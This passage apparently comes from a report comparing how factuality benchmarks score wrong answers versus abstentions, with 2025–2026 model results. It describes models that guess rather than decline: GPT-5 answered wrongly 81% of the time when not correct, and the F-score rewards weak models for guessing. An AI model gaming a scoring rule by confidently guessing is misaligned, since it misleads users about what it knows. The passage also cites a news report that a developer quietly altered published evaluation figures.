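Benchmarks for leading models differ in how much a wrong answer costs. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cleaned up SimpleQA by removing duplicates and correcting answers, which left 1,000 questions. They kept the F-score, which has no explicit penalty but does contain a hidden one. With c right answers and a attempts per 100 questions, the F-score is

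F = 2c / (100 + a)

An extra guess raises a model's F-score, on average, if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in the tests, 55.6%, so it gained on average from any guess with more than a 28% chance of being right. The formula that links thresholds to penalties converts this threshold to a penalty of about 0.4 points for a wrong answer. For a model with an F-score of 14%, the threshold is only 7%, so the weakest models have the most reason to guess.

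In the 2025 results, GPT-4.1 gave 39.8% right and 59.5% wrong answers, while Claude Opus 4 gave 19.2% right and 16.3% wrong answers and declined the rest. GPT-4.1 ranks higher by F-score (39.9% against 28.3%), but Claude Opus 4 ranks higher when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones (+2.9 against −19.7).

Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a separate run of the same questions, reports plain accuracy, with no penalty for wrong answers. Since August 2026, its prompt has told models this and instructed them to guess. Without that instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, so accuracy partly measured willingness to answer. With it, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Accuracy is now a cleaner test of knowledge, but it doesn't measure whether a model can tell when to decline.

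AA-Omniscience penalizes wrong answers the most of the three. Jackson and colleagues subtract a full point for each one and tell models in the prompt that declining is better than answering wrongly.

The same company, Artificial Analysis, also uses this test in a general index of model ability, but with a different formula. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the index and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Because the hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator, a model can lower its index score by answering one more question correctly. Suppose a model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly and 12 wrongly, and declines 9. If it then answers one of the declined questions correctly, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%). The test's contribution to the model's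 index score falls from 10.04 points to 10.00.

### Leading models in late 2026

Top scores on AA-Omniscience rose quickly. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in the tests by Jackson and colleagues, at 4.8. GPT-5 was more accurate, at 39% compared with 36%, but when it did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time rather than declining to answer. In later standings from Artificial Analysis on the same version of the test, GPT-6 Astra was first with 44.

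In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.2 first in early December with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it did not get right.

Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came third at 8%, so a low rate does not imply wide knowledge.

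Google DeepMind (2025) reported accuracy on SimpleQA Verified of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The 8-billion-parameter model in the retraining study answered 3.4% of the original SimpleQA questions correctly, so its response to factuality training may be a poor guide to how a leading model would respond.

Developers' own hallucination rates can differ greatly from these. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI's launch post for Astra gave a rate of 2%, evidently from another test or definition. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that archived copies of the post showed 4.2% earlier that afternoon, and that the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time.
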